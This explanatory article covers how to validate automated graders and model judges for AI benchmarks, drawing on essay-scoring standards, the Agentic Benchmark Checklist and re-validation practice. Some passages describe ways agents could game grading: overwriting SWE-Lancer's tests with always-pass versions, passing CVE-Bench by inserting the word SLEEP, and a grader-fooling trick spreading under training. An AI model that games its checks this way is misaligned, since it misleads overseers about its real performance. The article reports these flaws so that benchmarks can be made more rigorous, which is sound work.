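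When a few identifiable faults cause most of the errors, repairing them is usually better than correcting the scores statistically. If the 50 false fails all came from five tasks that required an unstated file name, fixing those tasks would correct all 50 verdicts. A statistical correction would spread the errors over all the tasks, including those the grader marks correctly. Its interval would also be too narrow, because the formulas treat attempts as independent. In the faulty τ-bench harness, replaying the tool calls corrected each verdict and changed the order of the agents, which applying the same correction to every agent could not have done.

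Repairing the grader also makes any later correction more precise. With the same number of labels, raising q₀ from 0.80 to 0.95 would narrow the Rogan–Gladen interval in the worked example from ± 8.3 to ± 5.6 points, and the PPI++ interval from ± 5.3 to ± 4.4. Fiedler points out that the human labels remain usable after the judge changes, because the evaluator can run the new judge on the same attempts. As with a reworded rubric, the evaluator should estimate the new error rates from attempts that were not used in the repair.

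Some grader errors remain after evaluators fix every known fault, especially when a model judges essays or other open-ended work. Evaluators can then correct the average score for these remaining errors. The corrected average estimates the share of attempts that the experts would have passed, so it includes any mistakes the experts make.

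## How much validation is enough, and when must it be repeated?

An evaluator who has measured a grader's errors still has to decide whether they are small enough. Educational testing has explicit rules for this decision, because computers have marked students' essays for decades and a wrong mark can lose someone a university place.

### Acceptance rules for automated essay scoring

The best-known rules come from a 2012 paper, *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* by Williamson, Xi and Breyer, who worked at the American testing organisation Educational Testing Service. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, describe three of them as common practice:

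- Machine and human marks should have a quadratic-weighted κ, or a correlation, of at least 0.70.
- That κ should be less than 0.10 below the κ between two human markers.
- The average machine mark should be within 0.15 standard deviations of the average human mark.

Testing programmes also apply the third rule to each group of test-takers, often with a limit of 0.10. WestEd's *Machines Imitating Humans* stresses that overall figures are not enough, because a scoring engine can be accurate on average and still mark one group too harshly. When the test-takers are AI systems, the evaluator can treat each system as a group.

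The loose rationale for 0.70 is that, at this correlation, the machine's marks account for about half of the variance in the human marks (0.70² = 0.49). This standard is lenient for a pass-or-fail grader. In the earlier example where half the answers were valid, the grader would meet it with a κ of 0.70, even though it passed a fifth of the invalid answers.

The limit on averages is also looser than it looks. If experts pass half of a system's attempts, the standard deviation of their verdicts is 0.5, so a limit of 0.10 standard deviations allows an error of five percentage points. A grader could meet the limit for two equally good systems and still make them appear almost ten points apart.

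### What fixed thresholds miss

Human markers are inconsistent, and their inconsistency lowers κ even when the machine is accurate. Casabianca and colleagues therefore study another measure, the proportional reduction in mean-squared error (PRMSE). It compares the machine's marks with the "true score" of each answer, meaning the average mark that all trained markers would give it:

PRMSE = 1 − (mean squared error in predicting true scores) / (variance of true scores)

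Suppose the machine's mean squared error against single human marks is 0.20, and the markers' inconsistency accounts for 0.10 of that. The error against true scores is then 0.10. If true scores have a variance of 0.50, the PRMSE is 0.80. To estimate the inconsistency, the evaluator needs a sample of answers that at least two people have marked.

The measures can conflict. Casabianca and colleagues mention a test question with a κ of 0.86 and almost identical average human and machine scores, but a PRMSE of only 0.25. A case study in ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021) shows how the testing organisation handles mixed results on five questions.

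| Question | κ between humans | κ between machine and human | PRMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

Only question 5 reaches 0.70 on both of the machine's measures, yet ETS had no major concerns about questions 2 and 3 either. There is a case for this leniency, since the questions have only two or three possible marks, which tends to lower κ, and the machine agreed with a human slightly better than a second human did. But ETS also says that its scoring models are nearly always too inaccurate to use when κ between humans is below 0.60, as it was for both questions. Relying on judgement can therefore mean accepting a weak result. The decision on question 1 was simpler. The machine did badly on it overall and marked one large racial or ethnic group differently from the human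 markers, so the testing programme left the question out of the reported scores.

ETS uses thresholds as part of a wider decision that also considers how much the case for the scores depends on agreement with humans, how the machine's marks enter the final score, and how much harm an error could do. With a PRMSE above 0.95, machine marks can replace human ones for almost any purpose. Below 0.70, agreement with humans gives very limited support for using machine marks. ETS also advises everyone with an interest in the result to agree on the threshold before the evaluation, so that nobody can choose one to fit the outcome.

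How accurate a grader must be also depends on how much its marks count towards the final result. Casabianca and colleagues took results from 11,532 pupils on an English test and added noise to the machine's marks on one question until the PRMSE of those marks fell from 0.99 to 0.46. On the full test, where the question carried 4.7% of the marks, 96.8% of pupils stayed in the performance level that human marking gave them, compared with 90.0% on a shortened test where it carried 8.7%. Likewise, a model judge that decides one criterion in a long rubric doesn't need to be as accurate as one that decides the whole result.

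### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Tasks set for AI agents may be flawed, and agents may be able to alter how they are graded. Essay-scoring rules assume that neither problem arises. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) therefore wrote a checklist that covers tasks and reporting as well as graders. They drew on 17 widely used benchmarks, earlier reports of faults and their own experience of building benchmarks.

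| Part | Items | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 10 | Clear out leftover data between tasks, keep the answers where the agent can't reach them, freeze the environment, provide an automatic reference solver |
| Graders | 20 | Reject replies that list every possible answer, measure how much code the tests cover, check that the agent changed nothing it shouldn't have, show evidence of a model judge's accuracy and consistency |
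| Reporting | 13 | Publish the data and harness, estimate the effect of known flaws, give statistical significance, compare with suitable baselines |

The checklist requires evidence that a judge agrees with people but sets no minimum level of agreement. An evaluator can use it to find missing checks, and can use the essay-scoring rules to help decide whether the result of one particular check is good enough.

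Zhu and colleagues applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in their tasks, seven had flaws in their grading, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. In SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, the tests were in a password-protected archive on the agent's own machine. An agent didn't need the password to replace each test with one that always passes, so it could score 100% without doing any of the jobs.

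KernelBench, where agents write programs for graphics processors, tested each program on random numbers but never varied the shape of the data or its layout in memory. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this inflated the share of programs judged correct by 31 percentage points. In OSWorld, websites had changed since the benchmark's release, which broke 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section and lowered one agent's score there by 28 points.

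The 31 and 28 points come from work that real agents produced, whereas the 100% is what an agent could score by cheating. Zhu and colleagues don't claim that any published score rose that way. Likewise, the 38% that an idle agent scores on τ-bench's airline tasks isn't the amount by which a working agent's score is too high.

They also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, a set of hacking tasks that Zhu helped build. One attack makes a database pause by running a SLEEP command. The grader looked for the word SLEEP in the database's log, so an agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query, even if the command never ran. This inflated scores by 32.5 points. In trial runs, agents also kept passing one kind of attack, which led the team to find a shortcut in the network that made this possible.

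Zhu and colleagues score benchmarks by the share of applicable items they satisfy. This score alone can't determine whether a benchmark passes, because the items differ so much in importance. SWE-Lancer would still be unsafe to rely on if it satisfied every item except the one about keeping answers away from the agent.

### How much error each use can tolerate

**Regression tests** check that a system can still do what it could do before. Anthropic says such a test suite should have a pass rate of nearly 100%, so that a drop signals a fault. A grader that always fails the same two valid answers does little harm, because the baseline already includes them. Random errors do more harm. If the grader has a 2% chance of failing each valid answer, 64% of runs of a 50-task suite will contain at least one false alarm (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). Reducing that to 5% of runs requires an error rate of about 0.1%.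 A consistent grader can still pass wrong answers, so the evaluator should also plant a few regressions and confirm that the grader fails them.

A comparison of two systems can be accurate despite larger grading errors if the errors are equal for both. Suppose 40% of each system's attempts are invalid. If the grader's false-pass rates for the two systems differ by d, the reported gap shifts by 0.4d. To keep that shift below one percentage point, the rates must be within 2.5 points of each other. When both rates are near 10%, measuring the difference to within 2.5 points takes about 1,100 labelled invalid answers from each system. Few evaluators can label that many, so they should treat a lead of a point or two as a tie.

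A grader used for **safety thresholds** needs a low false-fail rate. Suppose a developer must add safeguards once a model can complete 20% of a set of dangerous tasks. The grader passes at least a share θq₁ of all attempts, where θ is the true success rate and q₁ is the grader's sensitivity, so θ is at most the reported rate divided by q₁. If q₁ is at least 95%, a reported rate below 19% keeps the true rate below 20%. If q₁ could be as low as 70%, the reported rate has to be below 14%. Both limits must be lowered further to allow for chance variation in the reported rate.

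By the 3/n rule, it takes about 60 valid answers with no false fails to show that q₁ is at least 95%. A model that rarely succeeds won't supply that many, so experts may have to write some of them. Their solutions may be easier to recognise than a model's.

A grader used for **training rewards** must give very few false passes, because training makes whatever passes more common. Suppose a model's honest attempts pass 20% of the time, and one attempt in 1,000 uses a trick that always fools the grader. In a simplified form of training, each round multiplies a behaviour's frequency in proportion to its pass rate. The trick passes five times as often as honest work, so its odds grow fivefold each round. It accounts for 38% of attempts after four rounds and 76% after five.

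A random sample of 200 attempts taken before training would probably have contained no example of the trick, so an evaluator has to keep labelling newly passed attempts while training continues. Zhu and colleagues also require that a model judge be designed to resist adversarial inputs, and a sample of honest attempts doesn't test that resistance.

### What makes an earlier validation lapse

A validation result applies to one grader, one set of tasks and one population of attempts. Any of these can change.

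| What changes | Why the old result may no longer hold | Re-check |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's model, prompt or settings | It may make different errors | Rerun a fixed labelled set and compare individual verdicts |
| The task or its environment | The right answer may no longer pass | Rerun the known-answer tests and regrade stored attempts |
| A stronger system arrives | It may find solutions that nobody foresaw | Read its passes and fails, and add some to the labelled set |
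| The mix of answers | κ and precision shift, and new kinds of mistake appear | Label a fresh random sample |
| The experts' criteria | Old labels follow an old rule | Number each version of the rubric and relabel the affected attempts |

### A changed judge or environment

The fixed set should include ordinary attempts, edge cases and planted errors. Comparing overall accuracy before and after a change isn't enough. Suppose an old judge and a new one each agree with the experts on 180 of 200 labelled attempts. If the old judge's 20 errors were all false fails and the new judge's are all false passes, the score on those attempts rises by 20 percentage points even though accuracy hasn't changed.

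A new judge also needs to be compared with human marks, not only with the old judge. When ETS considered upgrading an essay-scoring engine, the new version predicted human marks better than the old one, with the PRMSE rising from 0.66 to 0.76. The two versions' marks had a correlation of 0.992, so comparing them only with each other would have suggested that the change hardly mattered.

Software can detect many of the changes that call for a rerun. *A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems* (Arora, Avaiya and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that computes a fingerprint from the model version, data, metrics and settings of a run, so the fingerprint changes if any of these do. The paper cautions that matching fingerprints don't guarantee matching results. A provider may update a hosted model without changing its name, so evaluators should also rerun the labelled set on a schedule.

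A benchmark's environment can change without anyone editing the benchmark, as OSWorld's websites did. Running every reference solution before each major evaluation would probably have revealed the tasks these changes broke.

### Stronger systems and different answers

As systems improve, a larger share of their remaining failures will be the grader's mistakes. Suppose a grader rejects 3% of valid answers and passes no invalid ones. If a system succeeds on 50 of 100 tasks, the grader adds about 1.5 false fails to the 50 real ones, so about 3% of the fails are wrong. If a better system succeeds on 98, the same grader adds about three false fails to only two real ones, so about 60% of the fails are wrong.

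A fixed labelled set won't reveal new kinds of solution, because it contains only old attempts. ETS recommends that people keep marking a sample of live responses even when a machine does all the official scoring. It also recommends comparing the distribution of marks with past results and watching for a rise in responses that the machine can't score.

Anthropic's general advice is less demanding. Anthropic considers occasional human review sufficient once a model judge is robust, although it recommends frequent calibration when grading agents that write research reports. Occasional review is reasonable while the systems and tasks stay the same, but it is risky when a new model arrives, because unfamiliar answers are most likely then.

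The answers being graded can also change even if the systems producing them haven't improved. ETS warns against assuming that results from unmotivated volunteers in a trial will hold for candidates in a real exam. Reweighting the old labels can correct for a change in the share of valid answers, but not for mistakes the old systems never made, because the labels include no examples of them.

### Criteria that shift during review

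People often work out what they want from an answer by reading answers. Shankar and colleagues called this "criteria drift" in 2024. In the shop task, an expert might at first accept any report that gives the right mean. After grading 40 attempts, the expert notices that some reports explain how they treated cancelled orders, and starts to fail those that don't. The later criterion may be better, but the first 40 labels don't follow it. A grader that applies either rule consistently will appear to make errors.

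An evaluator can reduce the problem by having experts read a small batch and agree on the criteria before they label the main sample. If the criteria change again, the evaluator should relabel the affected attempts and rerun the grader with the new rubric, since the old agreement figure was measured under the old criteria.

Grading standards sometimes drift without anyone deciding to change them. ETS notes that human marks can shift as markers gain experience or as their training changes, and it monitors them with responses whose correct marks are already known. Evaluators can use the same method by including a few early attempts in later batches without telling the experts. If an expert fails attempts they passed a month earlier, either the criteria have changed or the expert was never consistent.

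### What a published score should disclose

A reader can judge how far to trust a grader only if the evaluator publishes enough about it. A useful report would include:

- the grader's code, or the judge's exact model version, prompt, rubric and settings
- the results of known-answer tests, including the reference solution and an attempt that does nothing
- how many attempts people labelled, how the evaluator chose them, who the labellers were, and whether they could see the grader's verdicts
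- the four counts of right and wrong verdicts, separately for each system in a comparison, with intervals for the error rates
- how many passing and failing transcripts people read, and what they found
- known defects, their estimated effect on the score, and any statistical correction
- how many attempts the grader could not score, and how the evaluator counted them
- the date of the last validation, and what has changed since

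ETS recommends publishing a plain description of automated scoring for test-takers and a technical report on it for specialists. It also wants evaluators to state where a scoring model should not be used.

AI benchmarks have often fallen short of this. None of the ten that Zhu and colleagues assessed in 2025 met all the reporting criteria, and eight did not acknowledge weaknesses in their design or implementation. Zhu and colleagues chose these benchmarks partly for their popularity, so the figures may not apply to less well-known ones. They single out BIRD, a benchmark of database queries, as an example of good reporting. Earlier studies had found that errors in BIRD's stored answers significantly affected its results, so good reporting doesn't mean that a grader is accurate.

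The evidence from 2026 is less direct. Arora and colleagues compared their own tool with ten others that evaluators use. They found that none of the ten fully records where a result came from and identifies the run's configuration, and that only Inspect and Promptfoo do so in part. They were comparing their own product with competitors and relied on public documentation, so they may have missed some features. The comparison also covers what the software records, not what evaluators publish. Still, an evaluator whose tools don't save the judge's version and settings will find it hard to report them later.
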